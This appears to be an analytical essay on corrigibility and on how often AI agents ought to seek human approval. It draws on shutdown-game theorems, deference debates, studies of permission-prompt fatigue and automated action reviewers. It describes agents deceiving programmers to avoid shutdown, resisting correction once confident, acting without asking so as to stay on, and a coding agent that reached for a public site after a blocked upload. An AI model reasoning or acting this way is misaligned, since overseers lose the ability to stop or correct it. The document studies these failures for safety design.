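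The paper's first theorem shows why an agent might interfere with its shutdown button. Suppose the agent values normal operation at 10 and shutdown at 0, and there is a 40% chance that the programmers will press the button. Deceiving them cuts that chance to 10% but lowers the value of normal operation to 9. Honesty then has an expected value of 6, and deception 8.1. Deception has the higher expected value whenever the agent values shutdown at less than 7. A second theorem covers the opposite error, in which an agent that values shutdown too highly tries to get the button pressed. In both cases, the agent interferes because it values operation and shutdown differently, and the programmers' time is not a factor.

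One attempted remedy, called utility indifference, compensates the agent so that it expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. But such an agent won't give up any expected value to keep its shutdown behaviour intact. For example, if it writes software to run construction machinery, it won't spend any time making the machinery stop on command.

Costs can therefore lead an agent to neglect its off switch, even if it never attacks the switch. Suppose Rob moves to a new booking program, and connecting it to Alice's stop button costs 1. If an error-free Alice has a 25% chance of noticing a booking in time, the connection is worth 2 and he makes it. If the chance is 10%, it is worth only 0.8 and he doesn't. Soares and colleagues leave open how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour. An agent that preserved it at all costs might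 use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

### Corrigibility by degree

Freedman and Gleave find it unclear whether an agent is corrigible if it sometimes acts without asking but shuts off when told. They suggest treating corrigibility as a spectrum. In their examples, agents that failed the strict test of corrigibility usually paused, sought more information or fell back on cautious behaviour. These agents were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had just rejected, so they might still avoid the worst outcomes.

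Gleave doubts that strict corrigibility is attainable or even desirable, since an assistant that asks before every minor act would qualify. He contrasts assistance games, in which the agent tries to do as well as possible for the human, with corrigibility, which is meant to keep the agent from doing the wrong thing even when its model is mistaken. He thinks practical systems need some of both and that no good theory yet combines them.

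Freedman and Gleave don't define the spectrum, but in the hotel example one possible scale is the share of avoidable harm that Alice can still prevent. If she judges correctly, this is 100% when Rob asks, 25% when he doesn't ask but she has a 25% chance of noticing, and 0% when he has disabled the switch. A designer could then weigh a partial loss of oversight against the time it saves Alice.

This defence of not asking is convincing as long as Rob obeys when she steps in. But the scale describes his behaviour under his present beliefs, and he may stop being willing to obey as he becomes more confident.

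| Rob's range for U | Asks, at a cost of 5, if Alice's error rate is below | Obeys a stop order if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 12% | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | never asks | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | never asks | 0.01% |
| 1 to 101 | never asks | disobeys at any error rate above 0 |

In the last row, Rob is sure that the hotel is good, so if Alice tells him to stop, he can only conclude that she made a mistake. Rob would still have a reason to obey her if asking only lowered the payoff, but he loses that reason as he becomes more certain.

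### The problem of fully updated deference

The strongest case against relying on uncertainty is that an agent can expect its uncertainty to end. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an agent that thinks one of three goals is right. While pursuing the first, it sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button and concludes that the right goal must be the second or third.

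Suppose that a compromise between those two goals would achieve 50% of what is possible under either, while the humans would achieve 60% if left to themselves. The agent then prefers to shut down. But it may also be able to avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and pursue that goal itself. If it expects this to achieve 95%, it resists shutdown even while it is still unsure which goal is right, because it expects to find out.

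Designers can't easily avoid this by making the agent believe that it will never learn the right goal from people. The agent defers because it thinks human behaviour reflects that goal, and if so, it can learn the goal by watching people. If it could learn nothing from human behaviour, it would have no reason to defer.

Soares and colleagues had already made a related objection in 2015. They imagined an agent whose programmers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

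*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. It asks which colour they like, then fills the universe with paperclips. Asking questions is therefore not enough to make an agent corrigible.

Russell replies that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its starting beliefs had ruled out everything else. If its beliefs leave out the exact truth but include something so close that people get 99.9% of the possible benefit, he thinks people would probably still do far better than on their own. He also applies the off-switch argument to staying on to learn. Unless staying on is guaranteed to be harmless, the AI should propose it and let the human refuse.

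Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops learning well before it is certain, when "information value has dropped below cost of information". He expects its best guess at that point to be far from what people value. The AI can also foresee reaching that point and will protect itself in the meantime. An AI with a perfect rule for learning human values would never need correction, but it still wouldn't let people correct it.

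According to the post, the disagreement turns on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's argument works if this can't happen; otherwise Yudkowsky's does. The cost of asking favours Yudkowsky. His stopping point is the rule that Rob should ask only if Δ exceeds c, so an agent whose starting beliefs include the truth may stop asking before finding it. Costs also weaken Russell's reply about staying on, because an agent that thinks staying on is almost harmless will not ask permission when asking is costly.

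The objection concerns an agent that can resist shutdown and learn what it needs without human consent. Rob's decision to skip a burdensome question about a hotel is not evidence that he would do either. It does show that he stops deferring when asking seems more trouble than it is worth, and a designer who wants him to defer even when he is confident needs some other basis for that deference.

### Ranking deference above the task

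Nayebi ranks five objectives, called heads, and gives deference the largest weight so that it takes priority. The following weights illustrate this for the hotel example. They satisfy the conditions of the single-round theorem if the caution penalty is all or nothing.

| Head | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting directly or switching itself off | 280 |
| Switch access | 0, or as low as −1 if the agent's move changes whether the switch works | 200 |
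| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 140 |
| Caution | 0, or −1 if the agent's move has side effects on other goals | 130 |
| Task | the value of the outcome, between −60 and +60 | 1 |

Nayebi's proof compares the worst possible result of waiting with the best possible result of not waiting. At worst, an agent that waits also lies, causes side effects and gets the worst task outcome, for a total of 280 − 140 − 130 − 60 = −50. At best, an agent that doesn't wait is truthful, causes no side effects and gets the best task outcome, for a total of −280 + 140 + 60 = −80. Waiting scores at least 30 points higher, so the agent always waits.

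In general, if the task score lies between −B and +B, the weight on deference must exceed the sum of the weight on truthfulness, half the weight on caution, and B times the weight on the task. This holds regardless of how often the human errs or what each side knows, so it also covers the games in which Garber and colleagues found that the agent asks a better-informed human less often.

An asking cost that affects only the task score can't overturn this, because the proof already allows for the worst task score. With an asking cost of 12, the task head gives 6 for asking and 10 for booking directly. If messages are true and there are no side effects, the totals are 426 and −130, so Rob asks. Asking costs of up to 20 keep the task score within its limits of −60 and +60. For larger costs, designers would need wider limits and larger weights. The ranking amounts to a penalty for not asking that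 exceeds any possible task gain. If designers put a penalty for needless requests into the deference head, Rob would again weigh deference against the cost of asking.

Nayebi lists constant waiting under "shutdown when asked", but this is a stronger requirement than that of Soares and colleagues, under which the agent only has to shut down when someone presses the button. The game's rules also prevent the agent from going ahead after the human says "off". The theorem therefore gives an agent a reason to ask and to leave the switch working, but it assumes that the agent will obey a stop order.

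The proof also assumes that the agent scores every head exactly, but Nayebi bounds the effect of errors. With the weights above, if Rob plans perfectly and his learned total is never off by more than 0.1, the chance that he fails to wait, lies or causes side effects is at most 7%. If the total can be off by as much as 1, that limit rises to 67%. Wider gaps between the weights would lower both limits. Nayebi cautions that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

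The extension to many rounds needs a stricter condition, which is that the gain from waiting now must exceed the largest total loss that waiting could cause in later rounds. If the next round counts at least half as much as the current one, increasing the weight on deference can't satisfy this condition, because it also increases the possible later losses. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards, but applying the same limit to every round would also limit the gain from waiting now.

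Without this condition, the ranking can fail. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Alice will refuse this hotel and switch Rob off for good, but that she would approve everything he proposes later if he stays on. Each round counts 99% as much as the one before. The deference head gives +1 for each round of waiting, −1 for acting and nothing once Rob is off. By that head alone, asking is worth 1 + 0.6 × 99 = 60.4, while booking without asking is worth −1 + 99 = 98. The other heads can't make up the difference in one round, since each has a smaller weight. Rob would therefore book without asking, so that he could stay on and make later requests.

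### What the ranking leaves to the human

An agent that always waits for approval can still produce a bad outcome. Nayebi proves this with an example in which acting is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and the overseer approves every request. The agent asks, tells the truth, receives approval and acts, so it satisfies the definition of corrigibility, but the outcome is worth −2. An attentive overseer would have switched it off, for an outcome of −1. An agent can also benefit the human without being corrigible, for example by disabling its switch and then doing something useful.

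Nayebi restores a guarantee of benefit by adding two assumptions. The human must switch the agent off whenever she expects its action to be worse than stopping, and stopping must be worth at least 0 on average. The first assumption requires her attention, which frequent requests use up.

Alice also has to judge what the agent, Rob, tells her. Once Rob has met the higher-ranked requirements, he chooses whichever true message leads to the best task score. If that score matches Alice's interests, he has a reason to mention the facts that matter to her. But if his developer pays him a commission, he could truthfully praise the pool and leave out the cancellation terms. Nayebi relies on the caution head to block true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes, so it may not block one that leads to an ordinary bad booking. Soares and colleagues made a similar objection to penalties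 for deception, that an agent that still gains by influencing people has a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover.

The operator also learns less from each request when Tong's warehouse robot always asks. If the robot asks every time and truthfully reports the bracket's condition, the expected payoff is 201, compared with 271 if it asks only about faulty brackets. If it asks every time without reporting the condition, the operator lets every retrieval go ahead, and the payoff is −51.

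In return, an agent that ranks deference first always sends the human a request. In a single round, this rules out the outcome in which the agent doesn't ask and the human doesn't check, each because the other doesn't. Rob, the agent, keeps asking even when Alice, the human, has ignored every earlier request. If each request lowers her payoff by 1 and she approves it unread, she ends up 1 worse off each time than if he had not asked.

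## Where should delay and friction be placed?

An agent that ranks deference first asks for approval before every action. A designer could instead require approval for only some actions, for example by having the hotel's website reject any booking that Alice hasn't confirmed. This rule makes a difference only when Rob would otherwise have booked without asking.

### When force is worth its cost

If Rob shares Alice's utility and is calibrated, forcing him to ask can lower her average payoff but never raise it. He already weighs asking, including its cost, against his other options, so the rule changes what he does only when he would have chosen one of those instead. At an asking cost of 12, the rule reduces her average payoff from 10 to 6.

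The reason to require approval anyway is that Rob may misjudge the risk. Suppose an action is worth +10 if it goes well and −1,000 if it goes badly. Rob puts the chance of a bad outcome at 0.0001, but it is really 0.01. He estimates that Alice's veto prevents an average loss of 0.1, and asking her costs 1, so he acts without asking. At the true risk, acting without asking is worth −0.1 on average, while asking is worth 9.9 before the cost and 8.9 after it. Each skipped question therefore loses Alice 9 on average.

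A designer seldom knows that Rob is wrong. If Rob's estimate is right, forcing him to ask loses 0.9, so the rule raises expected value only if the chance of a hundredfold error is above 0.9/9.9, or about 9%. With the hotel's smaller stakes, an error must be much more likely to justify the rule. If Rob thinks U lies between −40 and +60 but it really lies between −60 and +40, booking is worth −10 and asking at a cost of 12 is worth −4. Forced approval gains 6 if he is wrong and loses 4 if he is right, so it raises expected value only if the chance of this error is above 40%.

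If a designer could write the 9% doubt into Rob's beliefs, Rob would ask on his own and the rule would be unnecessary. Forcing him to ask is useful when the fault may lie in his beliefs or in the code that acts on them, and nobody can tell in advance where it is.

### A sign error in the reward

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents a series of small games built around such a fault. In the first, the human knows a parameter θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and recommends one of two actions to the agent. The first action gives a reward of 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. The second always gives a reward of 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the agent thinks the first action's reward is 2 + 52θ. The agent doesn't know that such an error is possible.

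The faulty agent still learns θ from the human's advice, but this doesn't change its choice. It expects the first action to yield 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever she recommends. In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 contributes −2.5 to the average payoff. No other case yields more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does, and −1.05 with the best possible advice.

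Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey. The faulty agent expects to gain by carrying on, so it ignores the command and loses the same 50. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the human can recommend the safe action and shut the agent down if it does anything else. She then gets 1 from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

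Carey points out that the earlier theorems about deference don't apply here because they assume the agent draws correct conclusions from the human's orders. He also shows that testing the agent's model can miss a fault. Milli and colleagues had proposed that a robot obey for an initial period and check whether its model explains the orders it receives. In Carey's example, an agent cannot tell a good action from a bad one, so it treats them as a single action and performs the bad version every time. Its model explains every order perfectly, so it passes the test and then does harm indefinitely.

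Hard-coded obedience also fails if the agent can avoid situations in which the human can stop it. Carey considers two incentives to prevent this. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working agent shut down, so the human gets nothing from it. Compensating the agent for what it loses by shutting down works if avoiding those situations leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding them leaves it even slightly better off. He therefore recommends a small override module that programmers can verify separately, in an agent that has a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks this is feasible but does not build one.

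The numbers in these games are chosen to make the danger plain. If the chance of a sign error were 1% instead of 10%, the first game would be worth about 1.2 to the human without any switch. The argument for an override depends on both how common serious faults are and how much damage they do.

An agent may be able to get around a forced approval, just as it might a hard-coded switch. If the website rejects unconfirmed bookings but the hotel also takes them by phone, Rob can phone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case involving Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands on its user's computer. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt. The agent need not have been hostile to oversight, since a system trying to finish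 a task can treat a blocked route like any other obstacle.

### Alternatives to forcing every request

A designer can also penalize Rob for acting without approval. At an asking cost of 12, asking is worth 6 and booking is worth 10, so any penalty above 4 makes him ask. At an asking cost of 20, asking is worth −2, so no penalty can make him ask. He still books if the penalty is below 10 and drops the hotel if it is above 10. In general, the penalty makes Rob ask only if the asking cost c is below 18 and the penalty exceeds c − 8. If Alice never makes mistakes, a penalty larger than the asking cost keeps Rob from acting without approval whatever he believes, but it cannot keep him from giving up on good plans.

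Leaving the cost out of Rob's objective has a similar effect. Rob then asks as if approval were free, which is enough to catch the thousand-point disaster he had underestimated. But he also asks about the hotel when the interruption costs Alice 20, and the change doesn't help with an agent like Carey's faulty one, which is certain that it is right. A cap on questions protects Alice's time more directly. The household robot that He and colleagues studied has a limited number of questions and must act on its best guess once it has used them up. Under such a cap, Rob would have to save his questions for the most important decisions, which he would identify using the same beliefs that might be wrong.

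Alice could also approve many similar actions at once. With ten bookings, this reduces an asking cost of 12 to 1.2 per booking. A shared approval is safe only if the actions are alike from Alice's point of view. If she approves "bookings under 200 euros" and one of them goes through a fraudulent website, her approval covers that one too.

When the problem is delay rather than Alice's limited attention, Rob can book at once and let her undo the booking later. If k is the loss from a bad booking that she undoes, including any harm done before then, this is worth 18 − 0.4k, because 40% of bookings are bad. This is better than booking unchecked when k is below 20, the average harm of a bad hotel, and better than waiting four and a half hours for her answer, which is worth 14.4, when k is below 9. An undo period doesn't save attention unless Alice looks at only some of the bookings.

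The table compares these measures with an asking cost of 12 and k = 5. In the last row, Alice has a 25% chance of noticing a bad booking at no extra cost to herself.

| Measure | Value per booking if Rob's range (−40 to 60) is right | Value if U really lies between −60 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Rob decides alone | 10 | −10 |
| Forced approval, or a penalty above 4 | 6 | −4 |
| One approval for ten like bookings | 16.8 | 6.8 |
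| Book at once, Alice reviews every booking later | 4 | −7 |
| Book at once, Alice may notice and undo | 11.5 | −6.25 |

Grouped approval does best in both columns because the example assumes that all ten bookings are alike. Without that assumption, the choice depends on how much the designer trusts Rob. The occasional undo is better in either case than letting him decide alone, but it protects Alice less than forced approval does if he is wrong.

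### How people respond to approval requests

All these figures assume that Alice judges each request correctly, but data from coding agents suggest that real users often don't. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Careful users would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

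If Alice approved every good hotel but refused only 13.6% of bad ones, asking her would be worth 1.1 more than booking without asking, instead of 8. Rob would then be right to book without asking even if the cost of asking were modest.

The refusal rate also fell with the number of prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Of the testers who saw the dangerous command early, more than four in five approved it, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failures. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check, which is a reason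 to want an independent replication.

Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost everything. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found similar rules among the company's staff. They argue that friction creates its own security risks, because frustrated users give an agent full access.

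A user who switches off the prompts is applying Rob's rule for him. She judges that the answers are worth less than the interruptions, and like him, she can underestimate a rare danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. Some reports had both problems. The count can't establish how risky it is to switch prompts off, because it leaves out sessions in which nothing went wrong. But it does suggest that if a designer requires approval for every action, users may switch the prompts off entirely.

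People who stop approving each action may still be paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, which would resemble the last row of the table. However, users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). These interruptions improve the work, but they are weak evidence that users would catch a dangerous action in time.

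The longest record of individual reviewers comes from open-source software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Reviewers approved 28% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

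Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results best, but they did not measure whether the agents' code improved, and all four main agents received updates in that period. Better code could also explain why reviewers commented less. Their clearest finding for Rob is that the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a reviewer's record to 13.5 hours in the second. At a loss of 5% an hour, Rob would wait up to 11.8 hours, so he would wait 3.9 hours for a review but not 13.5.

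### Tired reviewers or uninformative requests?

If people review requests poorly because they are tired, designers should send fewer requests. If the requests leave out information people need, designers should add it. These remedies conflict when the added information makes requests take longer to read.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the first possibility. The chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action on request number ℓ is

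r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

In Turan's simulation, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. With C at 25, sending 64% of a coding agent's actions to the reviewer lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them lets 57% through, because the reviewer has less attention left for the actions that matter. These results depend on the assumed decline in accuracy, which was not measured in people.

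Under this model, the cost of a request includes its effect on later ones. Suppose Alice has 65 hotel requests to judge and C is 25. One needless request at the start of the day pushes each of the others back by one place, so she makes 0.8 fewer correct checks over the day. A correct check is worth 8, so the needless request reduces the value of her vetoes by 6.4, in addition to taking up her time. Rob would not count this loss unless his asking cost included it.

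*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that fewer requests are enough. In the experiment, 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group saw only the actions that a language model passed on to them. A third set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

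| Group | Average number of prompts | Share of the 7 unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 18 | 60% |
| Sees what a model passes on | 10 | 54% |
| Sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The groups with fewer prompts did not block more. Standing rules are a form of grouped approval, but participants mostly did not use them that way and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Yan did not isolate the cause of the difference, and added some participants to the third group without random assignment. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone. Some of the "unrequested" actions were probably welcome, since almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

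The evidence for better requests is stronger. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, the user has allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, which sounds harmless, but the agent made that file from the raw invoices. Volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests when a conventional prompt described only the next step, but 24% when a summary restated the user's instructions and traced where the file came from.

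The median decision took 33 seconds with the summary and 16 with the conventional prompt, and volunteers rated the work with the summary as considerably more demanding. They also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, 86% instead of 92%. With a plain chronological log of the agent's steps, which contained the same facts, decisions took 39 seconds and volunteers approved 33% of unsafe requests. The difference between the summary and the log is small enough to be chance, so most of the established benefit comes from showing people the facts at all.

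Whether 17 extra seconds of reading per request are worthwhile depends on how often requests are unsafe. If one in ten is unsafe, people spend about 9 extra minutes reading for each unsafe approval they avoid. If one in a thousand is, they spend about 15 hours. The second figure is optimistic, because volunteers who know that many requests are unsafe have more reason to stay alert than a user who has seen a thousand harmless ones. Careful review of high-stakes actions therefore works best when something has already filtered out most routine requests.

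### Can another model do the checking?

Both developers now use a language model as the filter. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can do little damage, and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user. A separate reviewing model approved 713 and rejected 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the rejections, so 3 actions reached a person.

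Most of this saving comes from the sandbox, which limits the harm from mistakes rather than detecting them. In the hotel example, this is like giving Rob a prepaid card with a low limit.

In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. The testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked, and they rejected only 6 of those it allowed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Having a person also confirm everything the check allows adds very little, at least under the conditions of that test.

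Willison (2026), who blogs about AI tools, agrees that constantly asking users for confirmation doesn't lead to safe behaviour, but notes that the automated check still misses 11%. He asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer, and that it doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. An automated reviewer can apply the limits a user has stated, but like Rob, it can only guess at preferences the user hasn't stated.

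### Do language models respond to the cost of asking?

The off-switch game with a penalty for asking predicts that overconfident agents will ask too little. Experiments with language models have found a different problem. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A model could answer each question itself or hand it to an expert whose accuracy was given in the prompt. A correct answer earned 1 point whether it came from the model or the expert, but consulting the expert incurred a fixed penalty and a further penalty for waiting.

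At the highest waiting charge, 1.5 points, asking always lost points: even a correct answer from the expert left the model with −0.5 or less, while answering alone scored 0 or 1. The models still asked in 21% to 94% of cases. In a simpler test of 46 models, 16 asked more than half the time at that charge. In the main experiment, raising the charge from 0 to 0.1 should have reduced asking by 10 to 16 percentage points, but in four of the seven models it increased asking by 12 to 14 percentage points.

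The models asked more when they were less confident, as the theory predicts, but they mostly failed to weigh their uncertainty against the cost of asking. They could read the stated numbers and tell which of two was larger, but in a separate numerical task they chose the better option only 59% to 69% of the time when they had to calculate its value from the accuracy and the cost. Training on such choices reduced the points lost by 59% to 87%, but made the models less consistent when different combinations of accuracy and cost gave the same expected score.

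In another task, a simple rule outside the model chose between the two sources by comparing their expected scores, and gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question over the models' own choices. It gained just as much when it used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence in the particular question. The improvement therefore came from doing the arithmetic correctly and didn't require a model that could predict its own errors.

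*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) reports a similar insensitivity in models that control robots. The stated cost of a question ranged from 1 to 10, and the best policy was to ask when it was below about 5 and otherwise act without asking. None of the models followed this policy. One always asked, whatever the cost, and another asked in fewer than 30% of cases even when the cost was low. A third asked in 11% or 89% of cases depending on how the prompt was worded.

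In both experiments, the models asked for help with a task and could not be refused, so neither tests whether an agent seeks permission before a risky action. The results still suggest that it is risky to rely on a penalty stated only in a prompt, because an agent may ignore it or respond more to its wording than to its size.

### Spending a limited number of checks

Suppose Alice can read 20 requests carefully in a day, and her agents take 1,000 actions. She should first check actions that could do great harm and can't be undone. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, Alice would have 8 irreversible actions a day to approve. The estimate relies on a model's reading of isolated actions. About half of them were in software engineering, so an agent that sends emails or makes payments all day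 would have a much higher share. Actions that are both irreversible and potentially very harmful should require approval, enforced somewhere the agent can't bypass, such as the payment system.

For actions that Alice can easily undo, an undo period afterward is better than a wait beforehand. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that each prompt should show whether the user could recover from the action. That would help her pick out the requests that deserve her time. The system that carries out the action should supply this information, because an agent that misjudges risks may also misjudge whether the user could recover.

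Grouped approval suits frequent, similar actions, provided that the group has narrow limits, such as one website and a maximum price. Approving a plan before the agent starts also groups actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. They are reading the plans, although they may be objecting to the agent's approach more often than to any danger.

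Alice could spend her 12 remaining checks each day on actions picked at random from those Rob would take without asking. Suppose, as in the first example, that Rob thinks 1 in 10,000 actions of a certain kind is disastrous, when the true rate is 1 in 100. After 25 days, or 300 checks, there is a 95% chance that Alice has found at least one disastrous action. If Rob's estimate were right, the chance would be 3%. Rob would never propose these checks, because he estimates that each is worth only 0.1. For a new kind of action, which has no such record, the designer has more reason to force approval, and can relax the rule as Alice checks more actions and finds no disasters.

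The number of careful checks available also varies from day to day. Wang and colleagues mention that OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can adjust when its customer-service agents hand a case to a person if staff are short. Handing over fewer cases is reasonable for decisions that someone can correct later, but dangerous for irreversible ones, which can do just as much harm when Alice is busy. If she has no careful checks left, a refundable booking can go ahead, but a non-refundable one should wait until tomorrow, even if the room may be gone by then.
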